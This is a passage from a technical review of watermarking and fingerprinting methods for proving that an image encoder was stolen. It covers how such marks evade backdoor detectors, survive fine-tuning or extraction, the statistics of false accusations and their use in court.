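DECREE also flagged two of the 64 clean encoders in the ArmSSL comparison, so it may still pick up a faint trace of the watermark. The highest MM-BD figure is uncertain because the Imagenette row lists four detected classifiers and 64 missed ones, out of a total of only 64.

Jiang and colleagues attribute ArmSSL's escape from detection to the spreading of the triggered images. That fits how both detectors work, since MM-BD looks for one favoured class and DECREE for one dense area. ArmSSL also trains its trigger only on the source class, whereas Feng and colleagues built DECREE for triggers that work on images of nearly every class. That difference alone may cause a detector that tries patterns on all sorts of images to miss the trigger. The ArmSSL paper doesn't report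 results with individual losses left out, so it is unclear how much each loss contributes.

Feng and colleagues had themselves tried to hide a backdoor from DECREE by making the embeddings of triggered images less alike. The encoder escaped detection, but the backdoor's success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, because the attack also needed all those embeddings to resemble a single target. ArmSSL avoids this conflict because it needs each triggered image's embedding to move away from that of the same image without the trigger, and the embedding can move almost anywhere.

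Newer detectors may do better. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) suppress each class's ordinary features before measuring its margin, so what remains is more likely to come from a trigger. This raised MM-BD's detection rate for DRUPE from 4% to 60%. But their method still looks for a class that the trigger favours, and ArmSSL spreads its triggered images over several classes.

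*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) seems more dangerous for ArmSSL because it checks whether a vector still matches its image. It trains an image generator to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's vector, then uses a second encoder to compare that picture with the original. If a triggered image of a plane has a vector among those of trucks, the generator should draw a truck. Spreading out the triggered images' vectors doesn't prevent this mismatch, and the owner can't remove it through training, because the ownership test relies on the triggered image's vector moving far from its twin's.

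Against DRUPE, their method found 80.2% of the triggered images, while DECREE found 0.1%. When only 1% of the images carried a trigger, their method worked well against just one older backdoor. An owner's test images would probably be a similarly small share of a busy service's traffic. Neither of the two newer detectors has a published result on ArmSSL.

### A thief who knows about the watermark

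Jiang and colleagues also tested the watermark against attackers with inside knowledge. One knew the trigger and planted a second watermark with it. Another knew the owner's images and the embedding method, but not the trigger. With prediction access, the test still detected the original watermark in every case, with p-values no higher than 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The strongest attacker knew the images, the trigger and the whole method, and had some of the training data. This attacker removed the watermark for two tasks, traffic signs and house numbers, but lost about 20% in accuracy. For the other tasks, the watermark remained detectable, but the p-values came close to 0.05. Losing that much accuracy would make many stolen encoders unattractive, though perhaps not all of them.

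Jiang and colleagues call such complete knowledge extremely improbable. It becomes more likely once an owner has used the watermark in a dispute, since the owner may have to show the other side the trigger and the images to make a convincing case. The suspect's service also receives the images during the test, in pairs that differ only in a small patch, which an alert operator could notice. Lv and colleagues advise owners to mix triggered images with many ordinary ones and to use several accounts, and the same precautions would make sense here.

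### Copies made by query

All the stolen encoders in these experiments were direct copies, some of which were later fine-tuned, pruned or attacked. Jiang and colleagues treat extraction as a separate line of research and didn't test it, so it is unknown whether ArmSSL would identify a copy made by querying the encoder.

There are good reasons to doubt that ArmSSL's watermark would pass to a stolen copy. Like SSL-WM, ArmSSL trains without the simulated theft that SSLGuard needed to pass its watermark on. The reference loss makes transfer even less likely, because it keeps the vectors for ordinary images close to those of the clean encoder. A thief who copies those vectors gets something close to the clean encoder, which has no watermark.

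Spreading out the triggered images might help ArmSSL's watermark survive extraction a little, since the classifier watermark of Jia and colleagues also places triggered images among ordinary ones and survived. But that watermark assigns triggered images to a single class, which the copy has to learn anyway. ArmSSL relies on the encoder sending different triggered images to different places, and training on ordinary queries does little to make a copy learn that.

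## StegGuard, ActiveMark and RandMark: bit strings read from an encoder's features

A copy made by querying the victim encoder learns to process ordinary images as the victim does, even if it never learns the response to a secret trigger. An owner can test for this similarity by passing a hidden message through the suspect encoder. A small network, the embedder, hides a string of random bits in an image or in the encoder's internal activations. The suspect encoder processes the result, and a second small network, the extractor, predicts the bits from the output vector. The owner has trained both networks to work with the victim encoder, so the extractor should get most bits right with a copy, but only about half with an innocent encoder, the same as random guessing.

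The verifier supplies the message at every test, and the encoder doesn't store it. The suspect encoder only has to pass the message on in a form that the extractor can read.

### StegGuard leaves the encoder unaltered

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *StegGuard*, train the two small networks around an encoder whose weights stay fixed. StegGuard is therefore a fingerprint, and an owner can make one for an encoder that is already in use. Training repeats four steps:

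1. The embedder receives an image x and a new random secret k of 64 bits, and returns an image x′ that looks almost the same.
2. The victim encoder turns x′ into a vector.
3. The extractor, a network with two layers, turns that vector into 64 numbers k′, one for each bit.
4. The embedder and extractor change so as to reduce the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{3WH}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + 0.7\cdot\frac{1}{64}\lVert k-k'\rVert^2$$

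where W and H are the image's width and height. The first term keeps the change to the image small, so that a thief can't easily spot the test images. The second rewards correct bits.

To test a suspect encoder, the owner hides new secrets in 1,000 pictures and measures the share of bits that are decoded incorrectly. If the share is below a threshold, the owner concludes that the encoder was stolen, but Ren and colleagues don't give the threshold's value.

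StegGuard tested three victim encoders. The share of wrong bits was 14% for a SimCLR encoder, 10% for one trained with MoCo v2, and 18% for a vision transformer trained with MAE. For independent encoders it was around 50%, even when they differed from the victim in only one setting, such as the batch size or the learning rate. As with the rotation test, StegGuard probably clears them because its extractor has learned to read the victim's coordinates.

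That would also make StegGuard easy to evade. *StegGuard* reports that the test still works after a thief shuffles 5% of each vector, but the thief could shuffle the whole vector, which would probably defeat the extractor, as it defeats the cosine score.

Ren and colleagues did test extraction, into VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and three sizes of ResNet. They also altered the extracted copies, which few other studies have done. The table gives p-values. For direct copies, it shows the weakest result among the three victims.

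| Later change | Direct copy, weakest | Extracted from SimCLR | Extracted from MoCo v2 | Extracted from MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ |
| All layers fine-tuned | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| All layers retrained | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| Pruned | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% of each vector shuffled | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

Every copy falls below 0.05. The share of wrong bits rose for about 80 epochs of fine-tuning on other data, such as traffic signs, then levelled off. Pruning had little effect until it removed 40% of the network.

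The error rate is a better measure than the p-value. A thousand images carry 64,000 bits, so if the bits are independent, the standard error of the error rate is only 0.2 percentage points, and an innocent encoder that returned 51% of the bits correctly could get a very small p-value. The nine p-values for innocent encoders in the main comparison are also suspiciously high, all between 0.89 and 0.99. In the same comparison, the density test of Dziedzic and colleagues detects the MAE victim and its copies, although Xie and colleagues later found that the test detected no masked encoders.

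### ActiveMark writes into a middle layer

ActiveMark and RandMark do change the encoder, so they are watermarks. They are designed for vision foundation models, which are large encoders that companies adapt to many tasks. Both use the public models CLIP and DINOv2.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ACTIVEMARK*, cut the encoder in two at a chosen block. The owner picks 1,000 ImageNet pictures and draws a random 32-bit message m for each. The early layers process a picture as usual. The embedder then takes the message and the first channel of the activations, which is one slice of them, and its output replaces that channel. The later layers process the altered activations, and the extractor reads a message m′ from the final vector. Training adjusts the embedder, the extractor and the later layers together:

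$$L=\lVert q(x)-\tilde q(x)\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert m-m'\rVert_1$$

Here q(x) is the original encoder's output for the picture, q̃(x) is the watermarked encoder's, and λ sets the weight of the message.

The choice of block rests on massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that far exceed all the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in the later layers of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP greatly reduced its accuracy, while setting them to their average hardly mattered. Chistyakova and Pautov reasoned that the block where such values first appear must strongly influence everything after it. By their measurements, that is block 12 in CLIP and block 18 in DINOv2. They tried several blocks of CLIP:

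| Block | Messages recovered without error | Average wrong bits, of 32 | At most 4 wrong bits after fine-tuning for segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 11.3 | 0% |
| 12 | 93.8% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 96.0% | 0.6 | 98.0% |
| 14 | 48.3% | 1.8 | 61.0% |
| 21 | 93.9% | 0.3 | 94.5% |
| 24 | 0% | 15.9 | 0% |

Block 12 is a good choice, but massive activations may not be the reason. Block 14 does much worse, even though it comes after they appear. The method also writes to the first channel, regardless of which channels hold the massive values. Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that the network uses those values as constants, not to carry information about the image. A large value also need not have much influence. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found in *Which the Eye Fears* that later layers of four language models read the coordinates with massive values only weakly.

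### RandMark adds noise to the images

*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) omits the search for a special block. The owner makes several copies of each secret picture with random noise added, and the embedder combines each copy with the message. The owner trains the whole encoder so that the extractor recovers the same message from every copy. This presumably makes the message less dependent on exact activations, which fine-tuning changes. At the test, a picture passes if the average number of wrong bits over its noisy copies does not exceed a limit τ.

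Both studies fine-tuned all layers of the watermarked DINOv2 for ten epochs and separately pruned its smallest weights. The table gives the share of the 1,000 pictures that passed.

| Suspect | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify products | 1.000 and 0.998 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuned to classify pets | 0.842 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned to segment food pictures | 0.990 | 0.750 |
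| 20% of weights pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Innocent: DINOv2 with registers | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Innocent: CLIP | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two ActiveMark figures for products come from different learning-rate schedules. RandMark survives heavy pruning better than ActiveMark but survives fine-tuning worse. It withstood fine-tuning better on CLIP, where 97% of the watermark was still readable after five epochs of training for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). Neither study compares the watermarked encoder's accuracy with the original's, so it is unknown how the watermark affects accuracy or how useful an encoder is with 40% of its weights removed.

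Both watermarks did far better after fine-tuning than ADV-TRA and IPGuard, two fingerprints made for classifiers. The RandMark comparison may not be quite fair, though, because its classification figures for those two, 0.021 and 0.000, match those the ActiveMark study reports for pets, while RandMark's own figure is for products.

### How likely is a match by luck?

Suppose a message has 32 bits and an innocent model matches each with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance of at least 26 matches is the number of ways to get six or fewer bits wrong, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

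$$P(\geq 26)=\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{j=0}^{6}\binom{32}{j}=\frac{1{,}149{,}017}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296}\approx 0.00027$$

That is about one in 3,700. The figure changes a lot if either assumption is wrong:

| Match rate per bit | How the bits behave | Chance of at least 26 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 0.027% |
| 60% | Independent | 0.91% |
| 70% | Independent | 11% |
| 50% | 16 pairs, each right or wrong together | 1.1% |
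| 50% | 8 groups of four, each right or wrong together | 3.5% |

In the fourth row, for example, at least 13 of the 16 pairs must match, which happens in 697 of 65,536 cases.

Extractors for image watermarks have broken both assumptions. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) found that one bit of their extractor's output averaged 0.95 on unmarked images instead of 0.5. After they corrected the outputs to reduce the bias and the correlations, the false-positive rate measured on 1.4 million images closely matched the formula. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, without this correction, a claimed false-positive rate of one in a million can really be about one in a hundred if someone chooses the secret message to fit the extractor's bias.

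Random messages largely solve this problem. If an extractor always returns 1 for some bit, it is right only when the message has a 1 there, which happens half the time. As long as the extractor's output doesn't depend on the message, each bit matches independently with probability one half, however biased the extractor is. StegGuard uses new secrets for every test, so an arbitrator could draw them.

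But the output may depend on the message, because the verifier has just fed that message into the suspect, and even an innocent encoder could pass on some of it. The obvious encoder to check is the public DINOv2 that the owner started from. ActiveMark's training keeps the watermarked output close to the original's, so the original layers might also carry part of the message. Neither study's comparison table includes the original DINOv2, although both studies count fine-tuned versions of the unmarked model as innocent.

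### The bounds on false and missed detection

For a single picture, Chistyakova and Pautov use the same binomial reasoning with a general match rate r:

$$P(\text{picture passes})=\sum_{j=0}^{\tau}\binom{n}{j}(1-r)^j r^{\,n-j}$$

With n = 32 bits, τ = 5 allowed errors and r = 0.5, the chance of a false match is about one in 17,700. The owner would choose the largest τ that keeps this chance below a preset limit.

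The verdict depends on R, the number of pictures that pass out of 1,000. The bounds concern an innocent model scoring above 600 and a copy scoring below 750, which leaves a range in between where the verdict is unclear. To calculate them, the owner samples 1,000 copies and 1,000 innocent models and measures how often their bits match. From these counts the owner takes a cautious lower limit l on the match rate for copies and a cautious upper limit u for innocent models. If the limits are the same for every picture, the bounds become

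$$P(\text{miss}) < \sum_{k=0}^{749}\binom{1000}{k}l^k(1-l)^{1000-k}, \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) < \sum_{k=601}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}u^k(1-u)^{1000-k}$$

Both papers report a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁶ and a false-alarm probability of at most 10⁻⁴. These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every bit of a message has the same chance of matching. The formula for a single picture also needs the bits to be independent.
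- The 1,000 pictures pass or fail independently. This is doubtful, because a heavily altered copy may fail on many of them together.
- The sampled models represent all the copies and innocent models that an owner might meet. The papers don't explain how they obtained 1,000 of each, and ActiveMark's comparison table has six altered copies and two innocent models.

The formulas also contain a mistake. R counts pictures, so they should use the probability that a picture has at most five wrong bits, but they use the probability that a single bit matches. Suppose a copy returns each bit correctly with probability 0.81. The formula then gives an expected 810 passing pictures and a miss probability of about one in a million. But the probability of at most five errors in 32 independent bits is only 0.41, so about 415 pictures would pass and the owner would almost certainly miss the copy. The mistake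 is harmless for copies that return more than about 90% of the bits correctly.

For innocent models, the mistake makes the bound too cautious. If the bits are independent, an innocent model would have to match about 84% of them for 600 pictures to pass. Requiring that many pictures protects innocent models much better than the single-picture test does, unless a lot of the message leaks through. It also makes the owner miss some copies. With 40% of its weights pruned, the ActiveMark copy scored 495, so it would be wrongly judged innocent.

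*RandMark* adds a second bound that avoids the mistake by starting from the observed share of pictures that passed, p̂. With N pictures, a cut-off of d and a small probability δ that the estimate is too high,

$$P(R<d)\le\left[\left(\frac{p}{a}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-a}\right)^{1-a}\right]^{N},\qquad a=\frac{d}{N},\qquad p=\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

as long as p is larger than a. It still assumes that the pictures are independent, but the bits within a picture need not be. Take N = 1,000, d = 750 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so that p is 0.083 below p̂. For the copy fine-tuned for classification, p̂ is 0.870 and the chance of a miss is at most about 2%. For segmentation, p̂ is 0.750, and the bound doesn't apply because p is below the cut-off. Even where it does apply, it describes repeated tests of a suspect like the one measured. A thief who fine-tunes for longer produces a different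 suspect, with a different p̂.

### Access and new architectures

StegGuard needs only representation access. ActiveMark needs much more, because the verifier has to pause the suspect encoder partway through a forward pass, overwrite a channel and let the later layers continue. In practice, this requires the encoder's weights or the cooperation of whoever runs it. RandMark's requirements are less clear, because Chistyakova and Pautov define the embedder's output as a vector the size of the encoder's output but elsewhere feed it into the encoder as input. If the embedder's output is an altered image, representation access is enough. None of the three studies shows that its extractor can work from a downstream classifier's labels.

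Only StegGuard reports results for extraction into a new architecture. ActiveMark and RandMark list knowledge distillation, which trains a new network on an existing one's outputs, among the ways to make a copy, but report no results for it. It isn't clear how to run ActiveMark's test on such a copy, because a ResNet trained on CLIP's outputs, for example, has no twelfth transformer block to write the message into.

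## From a test result to an accusation: error rates, base rates and dishonest accusers

Many of these tests produce a p-value, which accounts only for chance in the choice of test images. The probability that the suspect is innocent also depends on what else could have caused the gap, how often the test flags innocent encoders, and how likely theft was before anyone ran the test. A judge who hears that p is 10⁻¹⁴ could mistake it for a one in a hundred trillion chance that the suspect is innocent.

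### Small differences and large samples

For two groups of n images each, the t-statistic is roughly

$$t = d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

where d is the standardised difference, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose d is 0.02. A randomly chosen private image then outscores a randomly chosen unseen one 50.6% of the time, instead of 50%.

| Images per group | t | One-sided p |
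|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 4.47 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The difference is the same in every row. Training may have caused it, but so could a different camera, a compression setting or the way somebody sorted the files. The density test on ImageNet scored 100,000 private images, and with that many, a trivial mismatch between the two sets of pictures can look decisive. The random split in the 2022 protocol guards against such a mismatch, and a minimum effect size, such as ArmSSL's margin, also helps.

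### Counting encoders instead of images

More images give a more exact measurement of one encoder. To find out how often innocent encoders fail the test, somebody has to test many innocent encoders. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independently chosen innocent encoders all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with no errors, at 95% confidence, is therefore

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

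For the 64 independent encoders of Jiang and colleagues, this gives an upper bound of 4.6% on the error rate. Ruling out a rate above 1% requires testing 299 innocent encoders without an error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires 2,995. *Can't Steal?* reports a cost of $58.68 to train a small encoder, so training 299 would cost about $17,500, and large encoders would cost far more.

The formula also assumes that the encoders are unrelated. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports no false alarms in 144 comparisons for a fingerprint of image classifiers, which suggests an upper limit of about 2.1% on the false-alarm rate. But the comparisons used 48 models, all made from four originals by copying, fine-tuning, pruning and similar changes. If models made from the same original tend to behave alike, there are only 12 distinct pairings of a fingerprint with somebody else's original,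 and the limit rises to 22%.

### How many accusations are right

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 encoders, including 10 stolen ones. The test detects 90% of stolen encoders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. It flags nine stolen encoders and about 50 of the 990 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the accusations are right. In general,

$$P(\text{stolen}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

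where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and π the share of stolen encoders among the suspects. The table shows the share of correct accusations when the sensitivity is 90%.

| Stolen share of the suspects | False-positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The top row applies to an owner who scans the whole market for someone to accuse. The bottom row applies when there is already other evidence against the suspect, such as its having hired someone who downloaded the weights before leaving the owner's company.

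Forensic scientists often divide a test's sensitivity by its false-positive rate and call the result a likelihood ratio. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a data watermark for language models and discusses whether courts could admit it as evidence. In one setting, the watermark test detects 73.4% of guilty models with a false-positive rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio is about 73, which the paper notes is well above 10, a common threshold for "strong evidence". But if only one suspect in 100 is guilty, the odds of guilt after a positive result are 73 to 99, so the accusation is more likely wrong than right.

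A second test helps only if it makes mistakes on different encoders than the first. Two tests that look for traces of the training images would both wrongly flag a rival's own encoder if it was trained on the same images, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the evidence of theft.

### Why the false-positive rate is hard to measure

Zhang and colleagues doubt that tests for training data can prove anything about large commercial models. They define the false-positive rate with an imagined coin toss. A developer collects a dataset containing the disputed item, tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the item, and then trains the model. The false-positive rate is the share of training runs without the item in which the test still reports that the model was trained on it.

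Most studies estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on a single model with other items that the model never saw. This rate can differ greatly from the rate for the disputed item, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose that models trained without the disputed item have a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while their loss on every other unseen item is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the disputed item half the time, but trials on the other unseen items would show no errors.

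The unseen items may also differ from the disputed one. For example, news articles published after a model's training mention newer events, so they may score as less familiar for that reason alone. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, found that differences between kinds of text can look like evidence of training. It also found a real signal of training, but for most kinds of document the error rate was too high to accuse anyone over a single text.

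In 2024, Maini and colleagues proposed a version of dataset inference for language models that compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts in quality, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. If J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the published name, because reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages repeat it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that when a record has close copies, a positive score does not prove that a model trained on that exact record.

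### Drawing the evidence at random

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that starts with a random draw. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it measures how familiar the suspect model finds every possible number and checks where the real one ranks. If X is the set of possible numbers and the site makes an accusation only when the real number is among the top k, then

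$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

At most k numbers can be in a model's top k, and every number was equally likely to be drawn. If the drawn number did not influence the model, the chance that it is in the top k is therefore at most k/|X|. This bound holds however the model behaves, so nobody has to train innocent models to measure the false positive rate.

Planting random items in the data and watermarking the data with a random key both rely on this argument. Zhang and colleagues also accept a long passage recovered from a model as evidence, since the model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. That evidence suits models that generate text or images, not encoders.

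The objections apply fully to the tests on public ImageNet encoders, because nobody split the data secretly and at random before training them. They apply much less to the density test if the arbitrator splits the images at random before training and the owner never publishes them. An encoder made without those images or the victim encoder is independent of the split, so the randomness limits how often the test flags it. Even then, a positive result shows only that the encoder depends on the private images.

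A watermark can meet the same condition if its trigger comes from a secret key, as Lv and colleagues suggest for SSL-WM. An owner could compute 1,000 triggers from 1,000 keys, pick one at random and train only that one into the encoder. In a dispute, the arbitrator would measure how strongly the suspect encoder responds to each of the 1,000. An independently trained encoder may respond strongly to some of them, but the chance that its strongest response is to the owner's trigger is one in 1,000. The same ranking should work for ArmSSL. For SSLGuard it would take a lot of computation, because the owner trains the trigger and the decoder to fit the secret vector, and a fair comparison would need equally well-trained alternatives.

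Trying wrong keys takes little effort and can also expose a bad test. *LineageMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for tracing who contributed to a model, ran 200 checks with invalid keys. A competing scheme, ELLMark, accepted the keys in 176 of the checks, and LineageMark accepted them in one.

### Accusers who cheat

So far, this section has assumed that the accuser is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a dishonest accuser in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They surveyed 16 ownership tests, all for classifiers, and made false claims under six of them. They made the task hard by requiring the accuser to fix all the evidence, with a verifiable date, before the innocent model existed. However, the accuser had data of the same kind as the innocent party's, and submitted misleading test images to which many unrelated models respond in the same way.

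The six tests were a backdoor watermark with random wrong labels, the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues, a "blind" watermark whose triggers are hard to see, DAWN (which changes a few of a service's answers), a fingerprint made from images that fool the owner's model, and the classifier version of dataset inference. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the innocent model and the accuser's model had different architectures and no training images in common. The middle threshold is the average of the scores of innocent models and copies, and the strict threshold is the lowest score of any copy.

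| Ownership test | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Fingerprint | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Dataset inference | 81.4% | 72.8% | 100.0% |

The score is a rescaled effect size for dataset inference, and the share of test images that get the claimed answer for the other methods. All six false claims pass the middle threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark withstood the attack at the strict threshold, but DAWN also withstood it in this case. The two thresholds for dataset inference are reversed because, even with an honest accuser, one innocent model scored 90%, more than some copies. Similar data cause such false positives.

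The false claims also worked against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. Rekognition gave the claimed answer for about 68% of the misleading images, enough to pass even the strict thresholds. Under dataset inference, it scored 0% with honest evidence and 99.9% with manipulated evidence. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models. On CIFAR-10, even an accuser whose model was only 75% accurate could claim one that was 86.3% accurate.

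Shao and colleagues found the same weakness in other fingerprints. One of them, ModelDiff, measures the distance between two models' behaviour. For dog-breed classifiers, manipulated test images reduced the distance between the accuser's model and innocent ones from 0.131 to 0.093, which is below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

No published experiment appears to test a false claim against an innocent encoder. Lv and colleagues forged a mark for Wu and colleagues' watermark, but the encoder really was stolen and the dispute was about who owned it. *SWAP* (2025) considers false claims registered in advance against users of CLIP, but the disputed property is a soft prompt (a short learned input), not the encoder.

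Encoder tests don't look any safer, since a dishonest accuser could submit a biased decoder for SSLGuard, or a pattern for AWEncoder that leaves most encoders' labels unchanged. An arbitrator would at least have to check that the accuser's decoder or pattern does not flag unrelated encoders as stolen.

### Dated keys and neutral arbitrators

Without a dated record, an accuser can search for a key that fits a finished model. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) reports that forging a watermark for a classifier that already carried one took about 100 seconds and required none of the original training data. *MeMark* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks (whose units communicate in pulses), tested a claimant who chose the key after inspecting the model. The claimant raised the match from 16 of 32 bits to all 32 by selecting outputs that already suited the claim.

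The dated hash that Poursiami and colleagues recommend prevents this. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) points out that such a commitment also limits the real owner to the registered key. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

An accuser could still register a large number of keys and wait for one to match, as *MeMark* warns. In the earlier example, an innocent model has a one in 3,700 chance of matching at least 26 bits of a random 32-bit key. Someone who registers 3,700 such keys has a 63% chance of at least one match. A registry would therefore have to record how many keys each party has filed, and the arbitrator would have to require a closer match from anyone who has filed many.

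In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the accuser always had the earlier date, so checking dates alone would not have stopped the false claims. Liu and colleagues propose that the arbitrator train several innocent models and reject any evidence that flags all of them. A determined accuser might copy the arbitrator's models by querying them, then prepare evidence that flags the target but not those models. The arbitrator would therefore have to limit the number of disputes or charge for them.

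The arbitrator could also produce the test images. A watermark would require the arbitrator's involvement before every model is released, even though few models end up in a dispute, while a fingerprint would require it only once a dispute begins. *iSeal* (2025) gives the judge this role in a test for language models. Liu and colleagues say that it would not protect dataset inference for classifiers, because the accuser can tamper with the training data in advance. The encoder version should be better protected if the arbitrator splits the images at random, because tampering would then affect both parts alike.

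Innocent developers could protect themselves with adversarial training, but it takes three to 30 times as long as normal training and lowered accuracy by about three points. It cut the innocent CIFAR-10 model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for the backdoor watermark.

### A fingerprint with a fixed target

Shao and colleagues blame the false claims on tests that accept any similarity between two models' outputs. In their method, FIT-Print, the owner registers a target in advance, such as a small logo of 256 black and white squares. The owner then alters the test images slightly until their own model produces the logo, one bit per square. A suspect model counts as a copy if it gets fewer than 31.6% of the bits wrong.

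In FIT-Print's experiments, real copies got at most 22.7% of the bits wrong, while innocent models got about half wrong on average. FIT-Print flagged none of the innocent cases, while five older fingerprints that also work without access to the suspect's weights flagged between 4.0% and 39.6% of them. When the accuser also tailored the images to unrelated models, those models' error rates hardly changed.

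Shao and colleagues calculate that the probability of a false alarm is at most one in a billion. This assumes that each bit from an innocent model is like a coin toss. But the accuser has optimised the images to produce the target, and an image that produces the right bit on one model may also do so on another. SSLGuard's trained decoder raises the same difficulty. FIT-Print's main experiments used image classifiers, but one version of the method uses only the cosine similarity between a model's outputs for an altered and an unaltered image, so an owner could probably apply it to an encoder's vectors too.

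### Use in court

No reported court case appears to have been decided by a watermark or dataset-inference test of an encoder. No known licence or official guidance relies on such a test, though private contracts may. The method of Shao and colleagues needs a trusted third party to register fingerprints, and they note that there are "still no mature legal provisions" for this role.

Recent disputes over AI have depended on other evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a US court ruled that training on books did not infringe copyright. The court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of how the model behaved.

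Companies that suspect a rival of theft often sue over trade secrets, partly because other legal protection for AI is limited, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a federal judge had dismissed one such suit for good. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* says the judge did so because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A watermark might show that an encoder is a copy, but no test of the model can show who took the weights or what the accused company knew.

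It isn't clear that the law would treat copying a model through queries as theft. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether, if a model's answers have no copyright, learning from them is theft or just learning.

In US federal courts, technical evidence must be reliable. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* lists a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider. A low, measured false-positive rate protects the accused. Ertan and colleagues add that a test is reliable only if the accused cannot defeat it by disguising the data, a requirement that protects accusers. In their experiments, tests of whether a model was trained on particular texts became much weaker when the developer trained on paraphrases.

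An encoder test may be more useful early in a dispute than at the verdict. A positive result could give a court reason to order the suspect to disclose the encoder's weights and training records, which would be much better evidence of where the encoder came from.
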